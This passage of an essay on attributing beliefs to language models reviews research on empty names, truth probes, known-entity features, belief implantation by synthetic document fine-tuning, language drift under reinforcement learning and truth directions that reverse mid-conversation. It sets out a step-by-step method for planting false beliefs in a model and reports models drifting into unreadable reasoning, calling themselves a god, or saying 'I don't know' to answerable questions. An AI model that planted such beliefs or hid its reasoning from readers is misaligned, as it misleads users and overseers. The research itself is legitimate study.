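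No single translation of "dephlogisticated air" therefore works in every report. "Priestley believed that oxygen supports burning better than common air" is a fair report of what he believed about the gas in the vessel. But "Priestley believed that oxygen is air without phlogiston" would be a misleading report of his theoretical view, because he was explaining there what his term meant, and nothing fits that explanation. Always translating the term as "oxygen" would make Priestley sound confused about a substance he understood rather well, while a historian who always treated it as empty would have to say that he never reported anything true about the gas he had discovered.

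Kitcher holds that each use of the term refers either to something definite or to nothing, whereas Field appealed to partial reference for "mass". One objection is that this makes charity too easy, since an interpreter can say the term refers to oxygen wherever that would make Priestley's claim true, and to nothing elsewhere. Kitcher can point to independent evidence, such as whether Priestley had just collected a sample. Another objection is that Priestley moved between the two uses within a single argument without noticing any change. If Kitcher is right, Priestley sometimes equivocated, like the model that combined a fact about old Tarn with a user's statement about the new one.

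### Names invented for experiments

Researchers who study how models handle empty names need names that no model has seen. For *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) invented cities, countries, drugs, diseases and words. They used a program to assemble each one from letter sequences typical of real names. To remove any that already existed, they checked databases, had a model screen the results, and searched the web. Their sentences include "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate" and "Alostat is indicated for the treatment of candigemia".

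Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad label these sentences *neither*, meaning that the model has too little support for either the sentence or its negation. They tested 16 models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Probes with only "true" and "false" categories often confidently classified the invented sentences as one or the other, even when they could abstain in unclear cases. A probe with a separate category for *neither* did much better. A high score from an ordinary truth probe is therefore poor evidence that a model believes something about an unfamiliar name.

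However, the label describes what the model has grounds for, not whether the name is empty. On Sainsbury's view, "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate" is false because there is no such city. But a model may have plenty of support for a sentence whose name refers to nothing, as in variant three, where the model has read Tarn's whole manual.

Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, separate the two properties by adding names from fiction, which probably appeared in the model's training data but also refer to nothing in the real world. The fictional cities come from lists of places in books, films and games, such as Bikini Bottom from the SpongeBob cartoons. The drugs and diseases come from catalogues of fictional medicine, and the words come from Roald Dahl's books and from Dothraki and Na'vi, two languages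 invented for the screen. The researchers removed any that overlapped with real things or were words in a natural language. They also made a second set of invented names that imitated the spelling of the fictional ones, to check whether spelling alone explained the results.

They then asked 21 models whether true statements, such as "The city of Surat is located in India", were true, false or neither. In one condition, a hundred sentences containing invented or fictional names came before the question. The *retraction rate* is the share of the true statements a model had accepted before that it no longer called true. The medians across models were:

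| Sentences placed before the question | City locations | Word definitions |
|---|---|---|
| Invented names, spelled like real ones | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Invented names, spelled like fictional ones | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| Fictional names | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| Fictional names, only sentences true in the fiction | 0.17 | 0.29 |

The pattern was weaker for medical statements. The claims that models tended to drop included ones with ambiguous names, such as "Lima is in the United States", which is true of Lima, Ohio.

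These retractions don't show that a page of nonsense makes a typical model stop believing that Surat is in India. Switching from "true" to "neither" counts as a retraction, and a model that has just processed a hundred sentences about places that don't exist may just be more likely to answer "neither". The second half of the study suggests that little changes inside the model. There, Dies and colleagues left the models unchanged, relabelled the invented or fictional sentences as true, and retrained a probe on the activations. Median retraction rates stayed below 0.02 for cities, 0.04 for medicine and 0.08 for words. But this procedure changes only the probe, so it shows how separate the groups of sentences are in the activations, not whether the model would give up a belief.

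### How well one belief survives alongside others

The retraction rate measures how a whole set of answers changes. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, instead define a score for a single belief. They start from a proposal by the philosopher Hannes Leitgeb that a belief should remain probable given anything the believer doesn't reject. The *graded stability* of a belief P is

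γ(P) = (number of statements x for which Pr(P | x) > t) / (number of statements x)

Here x is any other test statement that the model believes or suspends judgement about, and t is the lowest probability of truth that the probe gives to any statement it classifies as believed. If there are 1,000 possible values of x and Pr(P | x) is above t for 880 of them, the stability of P is 0.88. To estimate Pr(P | x), the researchers run a sentence of the form "Given x, P" through the model and apply a probe to the activations.

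In the study's example, a model finds "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway" equally probable. If the model also finds it plausible that Oslo is in Sweden, its belief about Oslo is less secure. The study uses invented names as examples of suspended judgement, but no names from fiction. Part of a belief's score therefore depends on how the probe handles sentences like "Given that the city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates, the city of Surat is located in India". Every "given" statement counts equally, so one about an invented city has as much weight as a direct rival to the belief.

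Across 12 models, the typical average stability was 0.88 for city locations, 0.71 for medical claims and 0.74 for word definitions. To test whether the score predicted behaviour, Dies and colleagues paired beliefs that had similar probabilities but different stability, asked the model about each one, and then had a simulated user disagree three times. In 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject, the probability of the model's first answer moved more, on average, for the less stable beliefs. However, the median differences were only about one to three percentage points, and the confidence interval included zero in 24 of the combinations. This is modest evidence that the score measures something beyond probability. The researchers also point out that a false belief that survives every objection would count as highly stable. A belief about a program that nobody wrote could get a high score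 for the same reason.

### Signals for known and unknown names

A model that treats an unfamiliar name as familiar may make confident claims about nothing. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) looked for the internal signals involved. The researchers asked small versions of Google's Gemma 2 about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got everything wrong. They then analysed the models' activations with a *sparse autoencoder*, which breaks each activation into a small number of components, many with a recognisable meaning.

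In all four categories, some components were active almost only on known names and others almost only on unknown ones. The components that separated the two most clearly were in the middle layers. One was active on LeBron James. Another was active on two made-up names, the player Wilson Brown and the Beatles song "Turquoise Submarine".

These signals affect what the model does. When the researchers strengthened the "unknown" signal in the smallest model, it declined to answer almost every question, even ones about a famous player. When they strengthened the "known" signal, the model made up facts about Wilson Brown, though it had previously said it could not answer questions about him. The "unknown" signal also weakened the attention that later layers use to retrieve facts about a name. The effects were smaller in a larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

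Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. A circuit in the model makes it decline to answer by default. A familiar name such as Michael Jordan activates a "known entity" feature that suppresses this circuit. The made-up name Michael Batkin doesn't, so the model declines. When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features, the model fairly consistently answered that Batkin plays chess. The model can also make up a plausible answer without any intervention if it recognises a name but has no other information about the person, because the feature still suppresses the refusal. Anthropic cautions that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts.

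Both mechanisms respond to familiarity rather than existence. Ferrando and colleagues tested the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended, and the "unknown" signal was more active on them although the songs are real. A model can also recall a great deal about Sherlock Holmes, so his name would presumably count as known although he is fictional. The signals can help a model avoid inventing facts about unfamiliar people, but they can't be used to detect that a well-documented thing doesn't exist.

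A confident answer about Michael Batkin is also weak evidence of a belief. The model was never taught the name, so no text connects it with chess, and the answer may depend on the researchers' intervention. If the model made a different claim in the next conversation, it would fail Schwitzgebel's requirement that beliefs be stable. "The model believes that Michael Batkin plays chess" would then be false because the model has no such belief, whether or not the name refers to anyone.

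### The seahorse emoji

In a widely reported case from 2025 that involved only familiar words, users found that ChatGPT and other chatbots would claim there was a seahorse emoji, although Unicode, the standard that defines emoji, had never included one. When asked to show it, a chatbot might produce a fish or a horse, write that this was wrong and try again, sometimes for many lines. Many people also say they remember such an emoji, so the claim may have been in the training text.

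"Seahorse" and "emoji" are both common words, and many other sea animals have emoji, so a signal for unfamiliar names would have little to detect. The model can also get evidence against the claim that a seahorse emoji exists by trying to produce one and failing, whereas Le Verrier could not test his claim about Vulcan this way.

"The chatbot believes that there is a seahorse emoji" contains no empty name, so it raises no problem for any of the four rules. Its truth depends on whether the chatbot has a belief at all, and a chatbot that reverses its answer after every attempt is at best an in-between case. "The chatbot believes that the seahorse emoji faces left" is harder because it seems to be about a particular emoji.

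### Tarn without a program

Now suppose that Ines says "The model believes that Tarn encrypts its backups" in variant three. For comparison, suppose that another company announced a backup program called Moraine and never wrote it either, and that the model learned from the publicity that Moraine would store backups in plain text. If the model has beliefs, the rules give these results:

| Rule | Report about Tarn | "The model believes that Moraine encrypts its backups" | The belief about Tarn |
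|---|---|---|---|
| Fregean sense | True, if the model's sense for "Tarn" matches Ines's | False | Neither true nor false |
| Gappy proposition | True | True, but misleading | False |
| Reference condition | True | False | False |
| Abstract object | True | False | False |

The gappy rule does badly here because it counts both reports as true. Someone choosing between models needs to know that this one would recommend Tarn for medical records and warn people against Moraine. The rule even gives the model contradictory beliefs, since it treats "Tarn encrypts its backups" and "Moraine encrypts its backups" as having the same negation.

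The abstract-object rule is more attractive here than it was for Vulcan, because the company did design a program and the manual describes that design. "Tarn" could refer to the design, as the name of an unbuilt bridge can refer to an architect's plan. The design includes encryption, but it doesn't encrypt anyone's files, so the model's belief would still be false.

Kitcher's account matters if only some uses of the name are empty. Suppose the company demonstrated "Tarn" at a trade fair by putting its logo on another firm's program, and a reviewer wrote, "Tarn restored my files in a minute." The reviewer referred to the program on the screen, while the writers of the manual referred to nothing. A model trained on both texts could use "Tarn" to express both a true belief about the other firm's program and a false belief that is about no program. Ines would have to trace each claim to its source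 before translating the name.

Once she knows that nobody wrote Tarn, Ines could report, "The model believes that there is a program called 'Tarn' that encrypts its backups." This report is true on all four rules if the model has such a belief, and it makes the model's mistake obvious. But an internal test is unlikely to reveal the mistake to her. The manual has made the name familiar and the claim well supported, so a known-entity signal would probably classify Tarn as known, and a three-way probe would probably classify the sentence as true. She has to try to get a copy of Tarn to find out that it doesn't exist.

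## How training can change a belief or the meaning of a word

In all three variants of the Tarn example, the model's weights stay the same. But developers often retrain a model, and it can then be unclear whether they have changed what it believes or what its words mean. In August 2022, Kansas voters rejected the "Value Them Both" amendment, which would have removed protections for abortion rights from the state's constitution. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, fine-tuned a language model on thousands of documents that called it the "Value the Unborn" amendment and said it had passed by 52% to 48%. When a user asked how the vote had gone, the model answered that the "Value the Unborn" amendment had passed.

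The obvious interpretation is that the model now believes something false about the Kansas vote. Its words for the vote may instead now refer to something else, or to nothing, since no vote went the way the documents describe. If the model's belief has changed, the report "The model believes that the amendment failed" was true before the training and is false after it. If only its words have changed, the model might still have the old belief and express it differently.

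### How synthetic documents implant a claim

Slocum and colleagues wanted to know whether developers can give a model a belief of their choosing, which could be useful in safety work. Their main method is synthetic document fine-tuning, which means training a model on generated documents that treat a chosen claim as fact. It has four steps:

1. The researchers start from a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the claim is true. It includes background and consequences, so that the claim doesn't leave obvious gaps. If gravity followed a different law, for example, a reader would want to know whether the year would still have the same length.
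2. Another language model lists types of document, such as news articles and textbooks, thinks of ideas for each type, writes the documents and then revises them.
3. The researchers put a short marker at the start of each document and mix in an equal number of ordinary web pages. Without these precautions, the fine-tuned model tends to bring up the claim in answers to unrelated questions.
4. They fine-tune the model to predict the next token in this text, much as in its original training.

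Most experiments used 40,000 synthetic documents of about 500 tokens each, or 20 million tokens for a single claim. Generating the documents cost about $80. The model was usually Llama 3.3 70B.

The study compared this method with two others. In the first, the researchers put the claim in the model's instructions without changing the weights, using the most effective of 20 prompts that Claude had written to be as convincing as possible. In the second, they edited the weights directly with AlphaEdit, which changes one layer so that the internal pattern for a subject leads to a new object. For example, "the optimal temperature for baking a cake" could lead to 450°F instead of 350°F. A story about a vote doesn't fit this format well, so they had to break it into many short sentences.

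They tried 24 claims in four groups. The table shows how well the claims held up after training on synthetic documents. (The last column comes from a separate test on a smaller model.)

| Group | Example | Did the claim survive challenges? | Could a specially trained probe tell it from a true claim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine that contradict basic knowledge | Gravity weakens with the cube of distance | Often not | Yes |
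| Five subtle falsehoods | Children dream only in black and white until they are three or four | Mostly | Yes |
| Five about events before the model's training data ended | Kansas voters passed the amendment | Mostly | In two cases out of five |
| Five about later events | President Trump abandoned his April 2025 tariff plan within days | Mostly | No |

### How deep the implanted beliefs go

A model can repeat a claim without believing it, so Slocum and colleagues measured what they call *belief depth*, which is how much an implanted claim behaves like something the model learned in its original training. They looked at generality, robustness and internal representation.

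The researchers tested generality with tasks in which the claim mattered but the prompt didn't mention it. For the claim about cakes, they asked the model to write code for a smart oven, explain safety rules for commercial bakeries, and estimate what bakeries spend on maintaining their equipment, since hotter ovens wear out differently. Another language model judged whether each answer fitted the false claim or the truth, and the researchers left out ambiguous answers. Models that had the claim in their instructions or were trained on synthetic documents usually applied it, but the directly edited models mostly didn't. Training on paraphrases of a single description, instead of on varied documents, worked about as well for direct questions but much worse for indirect ones.

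In one robustness test, the researchers told the model that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. In the Kansas case, the model that had only been prompted then said that the amendment had failed, while the model trained on documents repeated the 52% to 48% result. In other tests, the model had to find the errors in a text that contained the claim, or a second model argued against the claim for four turns. Prompted models often abandoned the claim, but document-trained models usually maintained it. Longer reasoning also made little difference. When the researchers let Qwen3 32B reason for up to 1,200 tokens, it changed its position partway through in at most about 10% of its answers.

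To test how the model represented the implanted claims internally, the researchers trained ordinary truth probes on unrelated facts. These probes tended to classify the implanted claims as true and the correct ones as false, except for the most absurd claims. A stricter test used Llama 3.1 8B, with 20 false and 20 true claims implanted at once. The researchers trained probes to separate the false claims from the true ones and tested each probe on a subject left out of its training. These probes identified most of the false claims.

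That doesn't show that the model disbelieved them. The synthetic documents contain far more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and one such probe relied partly on internal components that respond to whether something is normal or conventional. The probe may therefore have detected the documents' style. The researchers had tried to prevent this by implanting true claims in the same way, but documents about a true claim are less likely to describe it as surprising.

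Training worked least well on claims that contradicted basic knowledge. A model trained on the cubic law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Models also seldom chose such claims when the researchers showed them full descriptions of the true and false worlds and asked which was more likely. Training generally worked better on false claims that the original model had found more probable, and that initial probability explained around 60% of the variation between claims on most measures.

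Even when training on documents had successfully implanted a false belief, the model often gave it up after a simulated web search returned the true account. The original model was also easily persuaded by search results that supported the falsehood, so this reversal isn't a sign that the trained model had secretly kept the true belief.

Another possibility is that the fine-tuned model is only pretending. Slocum and colleagues tested this in two ways. First, they told the original model to pretend that a claim was true, then gave it tasks in which a wrong answer would do real harm. It dropped many of the plausible claims, whereas the document-trained model usually didn't. Second, they trained a model on chats in which it had instructions to pretend that a claim was true, and removed the instructions afterwards. That model did not go on to accept the claim. Labelling the synthetic documents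 as false had little effect, except on the absurd claims.

So the model trained on the Kansas documents has most of the dispositions that Schwitzgebel's account requires, and the evidence that it is playing a role is weak. The model trained on the cubic law has only some of these dispositions, which makes it an in-between case.

### Training on reactions instead of claims

The synthetic documents state the implanted claim repeatedly. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that training can also shift a model towards a belief that the training text rarely states. The study started from Aaron Beck's cognitive model, the theory behind cognitive behavioural therapy. According to Beck, a person's core beliefs about themselves, such as "I am incapable", shape their passing thoughts, what they notice and remember,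 how they explain events, and how they cope.

The researchers chose three negative beliefs (being worthless, unlovable or incapable) and their positive opposites. They took ten models with between 1.7 and 70 billion parameters and trained a separate version of each model for each of the six beliefs. The training text consisted of the immediate first-person reactions that someone with the belief might have to everyday events, such as a late bus. Words that named the belief appeared in at most 1.2% of the replies.

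Wu and colleagues then gave each version a questionnaire with 96 situations. Each situation had six possible replies, one for each belief, and the reply to which the model gave the highest probability, adjusted for length, counted as its choice. Nine clinically trained raters who didn't know the intended answers had matched 79.5% of the replies to the right belief, compared with 16.7% expected from guessing. The main results come from five kinds of question that the training had not covered, including direct statements of core belief and questions about coping. On these, the models chose the trained belief 31% to 41% of the time, depending on the model, up from 16.7%.

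The study included controls for several simpler explanations:

- **Any fine-tuning might have this effect.** Training on emotionally neutral replies to the same events didn't reproduce it. In the three models where the researchers made this comparison, the version trained on a belief always chose that belief more often than the neutrally trained version did.
- **The model might be matching words.** No reply in the questionnaire appeared word for word in the training text. Items whose replies had the least similarity advantage still shifted by 15 points.
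- **A few sentences might give the belief away.** The researchers trained one model only on the half of the sentences from which the belief was harder to infer. The overall shift was smaller, but it spread to the other kinds of question in about the same proportion.
- **The model might have become gloomier or more cheerful in general.** If so, it should have chosen the three beliefs of the same kind equally often. Instead, the trained belief made up 46% to 52% of those choices. The exception was "unlovable", where choices of "worthless" rose more.

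These controls make it likely that the models acquired something specific and fairly general, but it is less clear that they acquired beliefs about *themselves*. The researchers also presented the same sentences as the thoughts of somebody called Sam, which produced a smaller but still substantial shift. In each version, the models' judgements changed by similar amounts for themselves, for Sam and for Jordan, who appeared nowhere in the training text. "The model believes that people are incapable" therefore fits the results about as well as "The model believes that it is incapable". Even if the model does have a new belief, it is unclear which that-clause describes it correctly.

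Outside the questionnaire, models trained to react as if they were incapable often said "I don't know" in reply to factual questions they could answer correctly, roughly three to six times as often as models trained to react as if they were capable. The first group may underestimate what they know, or they may now use "I don't know" to express reluctance instead of ignorance. One way to find out would be to test how a model from this group interprets the sentence when other people use it. If it still takes a user's "I don't know" to mean that the user lacks the answer, the sentence has probably kept its meaning, and the model's view of itself has changed.

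### False belief, new meaning or empty name

Suppose someone fine-tunes Ines's model on 40,000 documents in which Tarn stores its backups in plain text. The real program still exists under the name Tarn and still encrypts its backups. The retrained model accepts the sentence "Tarn stores its backups in plain text".

On a causal theory, the model now has a false belief about Tarn. The people who ordered the documents used "Tarn" for the program, and the model that wrote them took the name from their description. Someone who invents a scandal about a neighbour is still talking about the neighbour. Likewise, "Value the Unborn" is the wrong name for the August 2022 vote in Kansas, but the documents still use it to refer to that vote. Some other names in the study are empty. They never stood for anyone or anything, because they trace back only to the descriptions that introduced them. Examples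 are Dr Elena Marconi, whom the documents credit with discovering a pattern in financial trading, and Meridian, which they describe as the capital of a third main island of New Zealand.

Evans's idea of a dominant source makes the verdict on Tarn less certain, because the new information comes from an invented story. Unlike in variant two, there is no other program that the name could come to refer to. But if the story had replaced nearly everything the model learned from the manual, Evans might say that "Tarn" in the model's answers no longer referred to anything. Training on a single false claim seems unlikely to do this, because the model presumably keeps most of what it knew about the program.

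A descriptive theory is more likely to make the name empty. If "Tarn" stands for whatever fits the model's description, and that description now includes plain-text storage, nothing may fit it. The result depends on which parts of the description determine the word's meaning. No force obeys the cubic law, so a model's word "gravity" would be empty if the law were part of its meaning. If "gravity" means whatever makes things fall and keeps planets in their orbits, it still refers to gravity, and the model is wrong about how gravity works. The second result seems better, because if every important mistake made a word refer to something else, or to nothing, it would be too hard to be wrong about anything.

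An interpretationist looks for the reading on which the model's behaviour makes the most sense. Somebody could make "Cakes bake at 450°F" true by deciding that the model's "cake" means some other food that needs a hotter oven, but then the model's remarks about frosting and birthdays would be false or bizarre. It is simpler to attribute one false belief about cakes and keep the usual meaning of the word. The document-trained models also behaved as if they and the model arguing against them were discussing the same thing. They told that model it was wrong, and Qwen3 32B mentioned that 350°F was common advice before settling on 450°F. This is good evidence against a deliberate change of meaning but weaker evidence against an unnoticed one, because two people who unknowingly use "Tarn" for different programs can also argue at length about whether Tarn encrypts its backups.

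The following observations would help to separate a false belief from a new meaning in the case of Tarn:

| Test after retraining | If the model has a new belief about Tarn | If its word "Tarn" means something else |
|---|---|---|
| Ask about the program under another name that the model already connected with it | The answer changes too | The old answer remains |
| Describe the program without naming it and ask how it stores backups | "In plain text" | "Encrypted" |
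| Ask whether "Tarn" is the program described in the original manual | Yes | No, or the model describes a different program |
| Show the model an encrypted backup made by Tarn | It gives up the claim or questions the evidence | It treats the file as coming from some other program |

In the first test, if the model never connected the two names, like "Tarn" and "Corrie", an unchanged answer shows only that it hasn't applied its new belief under the second name. As in variant three, no test of the model alone can show that a name is empty.

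Some of Slocum and colleagues' results are relevant to changes of meaning, though the study wasn't designed to test for them. The synthetic documents were all in English, yet the models gave the implanted answers about as often when asked in Spanish, Russian, Arabic or Korean as in English. So the training didn't just change how the models used particular English words, though it could still have changed an internal pattern that several languages share. The user who asked about the Kansas vote used neither name for the amendment and described the vote in ordinary words, including the state and the month. It is hard to see which of those words could have changed its meaning, so a false belief is the best explanation in this case.

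A more direct test would be to ask the same model about the "Value Them Both" amendment. When the researchers challenged the model that had only received the false story in its instructions, it wrote on its own that "Value the Unborn" was also known as "Value Them Both" and that voters had rejected it. Challenged the same way, the document-trained model used only the new name and repeated that the amendment had passed.

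### Rewarding only the final answer

Synthetic documents supply the words that the model learns to produce, but reinforcement learning often doesn't. In reinforcement learning with verifiable reward, a model writes reasoning and an answer, and a program checks only whether the answer is correct. The reward is the same whether the reasoning is clear, odd or unreadable, so it doesn't directly encourage the model to use words as people do.

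Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, studied how far a model's language can move under this kind of training. They compare the model's distribution of outputs, π, with a distribution P that represents what people would write. Neither is a distribution over single words. For each prompt x, both give a probability to every combination of a stretch of reasoning z and an answer y. The *language drift* of the model is

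LD(π) = E_x [ D_KL( P(· | x) ‖ π(· | x) ) ]

The letter E stands for the average over prompts that people would write. D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one distribution stands in for another:

D_KL(P ‖ π) = Σ P(z, y | x) × ln [ P(z, y | x) / π(z, y | x) ]

Suppose people give one of two answers to a prompt, each half the time. If the model does the same, the divergence is 0. If it gives the first answer 90% of the time and the second 10%, the divergence is about 0.51. At 99% and 1% it is about 1.61, and if the model never gives the second answer it is infinite. Drift is therefore high when a model rarely or never gives answers that people would give.

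Nobody knows P, so Sullivan and Koller can't calculate a real model's drift. They prove three general results about it:

- *Rewarding only the answer sets no upper limit on drift.* Imagine a model that always writes the reasoning people would be least likely to write, followed by the answer most likely to earn the reward. A developer could mix this model with the starting model in ever larger proportions. The expected reward would never fall, but the drift would grow without limit.
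- *Supervised fine-tuning does set a limit.* This kind of training makes the model imitate a fixed set of examples, reasoning included. The examples are a fixed distance from human language, and a model that keeps getting closer to them, or at least no further away, can't drift indefinitely.
- *Allowing more drift always allows a higher maximum reward.* Whatever limit a developer sets, some model beyond that limit has a higher expected reward than any model within it.

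The first result is about what is possible. Sullivan and Koller count any sequence of checkpoints as a training run if the expected reward never goes down, including sequences that no real training method would produce. They say that reinforcement learning permits drift but doesn't by itself cause it, and they cite evidence that reinforcement learning tends to find solutions close to the starting model.

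The proof of the third result doesn't establish that readable reasoning must come at the expense of performance, though Sullivan and Koller suggest that it does. The proof assumes that people give at least a tiny probability to every possible answer, so a model that never gives a wrong answer has infinite drift even if its reasoning is in perfect English. Sullivan and Koller accept that drift in this sense can come entirely from the answers, but they argue that it would still affect the reasoning in tasks that people usually get wrong. In their view, a model that wrote human-like but mistaken reasoning and then gave the right answer would be interpreting that reasoning in a new way. But the model might instead be ignoring its reasoning, in which case the words wouldn't need a new interpretation.

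### The experiment on school mathematics

Sullivan and Koller suspect that drift arises when a task is new to a model. If the model can already do the task, training only has to make its existing behaviour more reliable. Otherwise, training has to produce new behaviour, which may include new ways of using language.

They tested this with three small models and GSM8K, a set of school math word problems with worked solutions. They trained each model five times with reinforcement learning and five times with supervised fine-tuning, using different random seeds. To measure how readable the reasoning was, they cut off each piece of reasoning at ten points, from the beginning to 90% of the way through. At each point, three other language models guessed the trained model's answer from the partial reasoning alone, without seeing the problem. A guess counted as right if it matched the trained model's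 answer, even if that answer was wrong. In a second test, the other four models from the same group of five did the guessing.

The last two columns of the table summarise the difference in readability across all cut-off points. A negative number means the reasoning was harder to follow after reinforcement learning than after supervised fine-tuning.

| Model | Accuracy before training | After reinforcement learning | After supervised fine-tuning | Difference for other models | Difference within the group |
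|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 8% | 23% | 32% | −0.24 | −0.17 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 3% | 12% | 24% | −0.17 | −0.09 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 61% | 79% | 63% | +0.02 | +0.56 |

The accuracy before training counts a correct first answer even if the model then went on to write new problems. Qwen often did this, so much of what it had to learn was when to stop. Its reasoning was about as readable after reinforcement learning as after supervised fine-tuning. Llama and Gemma could hardly do the task at first, and their reasoning became harder to follow. The pattern was much the same when the researchers compared checkpoints with similar accuracy, so it isn't just a result of Llama and Gemma doing better under supervised training.

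This fits the hypothesis, but only three models were tested. Qwen was the only one that could already do much of the task, and it may differ from the others in other ways that matter. The readers were also small models, with about a billion parameters or fewer, and a more capable reader might have done better.

### From unusual wording to a new meaning

Reasoning can also be hard to follow because it is clumsy, repetitive or badly ordered. One of the trained Llama models had to work out how many jewels Siobhan has if she has two fewer than Aaron, who has 25. It got the right answer but wrote "2 - 25 = 23". This could be a slip, or the model could be using the minus sign to mean "fewer than".

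The definition of drift doesn't distinguish between these readings because it compares strings of words, not what the words stand for. Drift can be high even when every word keeps its meaning. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, for example, switched between English and Chinese in its reasoning, but Sullivan and Koller doubt that this is real drift, since bilingual people do the same. They also quote a sentence in the style of Anthropic's Claude models, "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land". The wording is unusual, but a programmer can work out that it means only owners can merge. Drift can also be zero when a word's meaning differs, since people on Earth and Twin Earth could write exactly the same sentences about "water" while referring to different liquids.

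The study's best example of a possible change of meaning is a problem in which John adopts a dog and takes it to a groomer, who charges $100 and offers him a 30% discount. The question is how much the grooming costs. A Llama model trained with reinforcement learning wrote that the total cost of the *dog* was $100, the discount was $30, and the cost of the dog after the discount was $70. It then correctly answered that the grooming cost $70.

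Sullivan and Koller say that the model confuses the cost of the dog, which the problem never mentions, with the cost of the grooming. Taken literally, its reasoning expresses a false belief about the price of a dog. But "the cost of the dog" might have become the model's phrase for the cost of grooming one. Someone leaving the groomer's might likewise say "The dog was seventy dollars" without thinking they had just bought a dog. The phrase might also mean nothing in particular, if the model has only learned to write "the total cost of" followed by whatever noun is prominent in the problem.

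An interpretationist has some reason to prefer the second reading, because it makes every step of the calculation correct. In the cake case, by contrast, a new meaning would have made more of the model's statements false. On a causal theory, "dog" still refers to dogs, because the model learned the word from people who used it for dogs. A causal theorist could accept that the whole phrase has acquired a new use, but would want to see the model use it consistently.

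A better test would be a problem that gives prices for both adopting the dog and grooming it. If the model kept using "the cost of the dog" to mean the grooming price across many such problems, the phrase would have a new meaning in its reasoning. If it used the phrase for the adoption price instead, its earlier wording would have been merely imprecise.

Researchers could also change the phrase to "the cost of the grooming" in the middle of the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. In a cruder test, Sullivan and Koller replaced a model's reasoning with reasoning of similar length from another problem, and found that the model's original answer became less likely. This shows that the content of the reasoning matters, but the swap replaced the numbers as well as the words, so the answer could depend on "100" and "30" and not on the words about the dog.

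An earlier kind of experiment provides better evidence of changed meanings. Sullivan and Koller mention a 2020 study in which Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman trained older language models to play referential games with one another and observed that the meanings of words shifted. In such a game, one player typically describes an object and the other has to pick it out. If both adapt together, they can succeed even when "dog" comes to stand for cats. The researchers know which object the first player was describing, so they can check what its word stands for.

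The mathematics problems have no second player to keep a new usage stable. The five Llama models trained with reinforcement learning were also worse at following one another's reasoning than the five trained on worked solutions, and the same was true of Gemma. Although they had started from the same weights and practised on the same problems, their language had diverged. If one of them used "the cost of the dog" for the cost of grooming, an evaluator would have no reason to expect another to use it the same way. A same-words report based on one model's reasoning could therefore be false of another, even if both believed the same thing about what John paid.

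## Changes during use: context, renamed things and new model versions

A report of a model's beliefs can also go out of date even if nobody retrains it. A conversation can change the model's answers and activations, the world can change, and a developer can put a different model behind the same product name.

### A truth direction that reversed

In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether a truth direction found outside a conversation still works inside one. They gave Gemma 3 27B yes-or-no questions such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?", each followed once by "Yes" and once by "No", and recorded the model's activations as it processed the answer. They then trained a probe to separate factual answers from non-factual ones.

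They summarised the probe's results in a margin score:

margin = Σ [φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)]

Here φ is the probe's score before it is converted into a probability, a⁺ is the factual answer to question q, and a⁻ is the other answer. If "No" scores 3 and "Yes" scores −2 for the question about sound, that question adds 5 to the margin. If the scores are swapped, it adds −5. A negative margin means that, on balance, the probe rates the wrong answers as more factual.

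The first test used a short script in which the user says it is opposite day and asks for the opposite of every real answer. The model's scripted lines include the claim that the Earth is larger than the Sun. After this script, the margin on new science questions became negative. A direction trained on ethical questions also reversed.

The researchers trained a new probe on questions both with and without the opposite-day script, to rule out one that merely tracked the prescribed answer. The new probe had to classify factual answers as factual even when the script called for the opposite. They then replayed two conversations that Gemma had not written. In one, a model discusses whether it is conscious. In the other, it describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. The margin stayed roughly the same on general science questions but became negative on questions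 about each conversation's topic.

Gemma's answers changed in a similar way. The table shows how many were factual by the researchers' standard:

| Questions about | No conversation | Opposite day | Consciousness conversation | Chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | not tested |
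| Chakras | 77.8% | not tested | not tested | 0% |

The results for consciousness depend on counting "No" as the factual answer to "Do you experience qualia?" (conscious experiences), and some philosophers would dispute that answer. This objection applies less to the chakras conversation.

Stories had much less effect than the conversations. After Gemma had apparently written a story about a civilisation inside the Sun, its margin on questions about the story hardly changed. A story about a conscious language model also called Gemma had more effect.

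### What the reversal could mean

Gemma's beliefs may have changed, since its answers and activations moved together, as they should when a belief changes. But they also moved back very easily. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model about whether they were conscious, the direction switched back and forth depending on whose turn it was. In another test, the researchers added to the chakras conversation one exchange in which the model criticised its earlier answers, and the margin recovered substantially but not completely. Schwitzgebel's account requires a belief to be fairly stable unless the believer meets new evidence, which a change of speaker does not provide.

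Another interpretation is that "yes" and "no" had swapped meanings. This fits opposite day well. If Gemma used "Yes" to mean no, its "Yes" in reply to "Is the Earth larger than the Sun?" expressed a truth, and the first probe correctly classified it as factual. But a swap doesn't fit the chakras conversation, because it would have reversed the answers on general science too. There, the "you" in "Are you a large language model?" may instead have come to refer to the god in the script, which would help explain why accuracy on identity questions fell to 63.3%.

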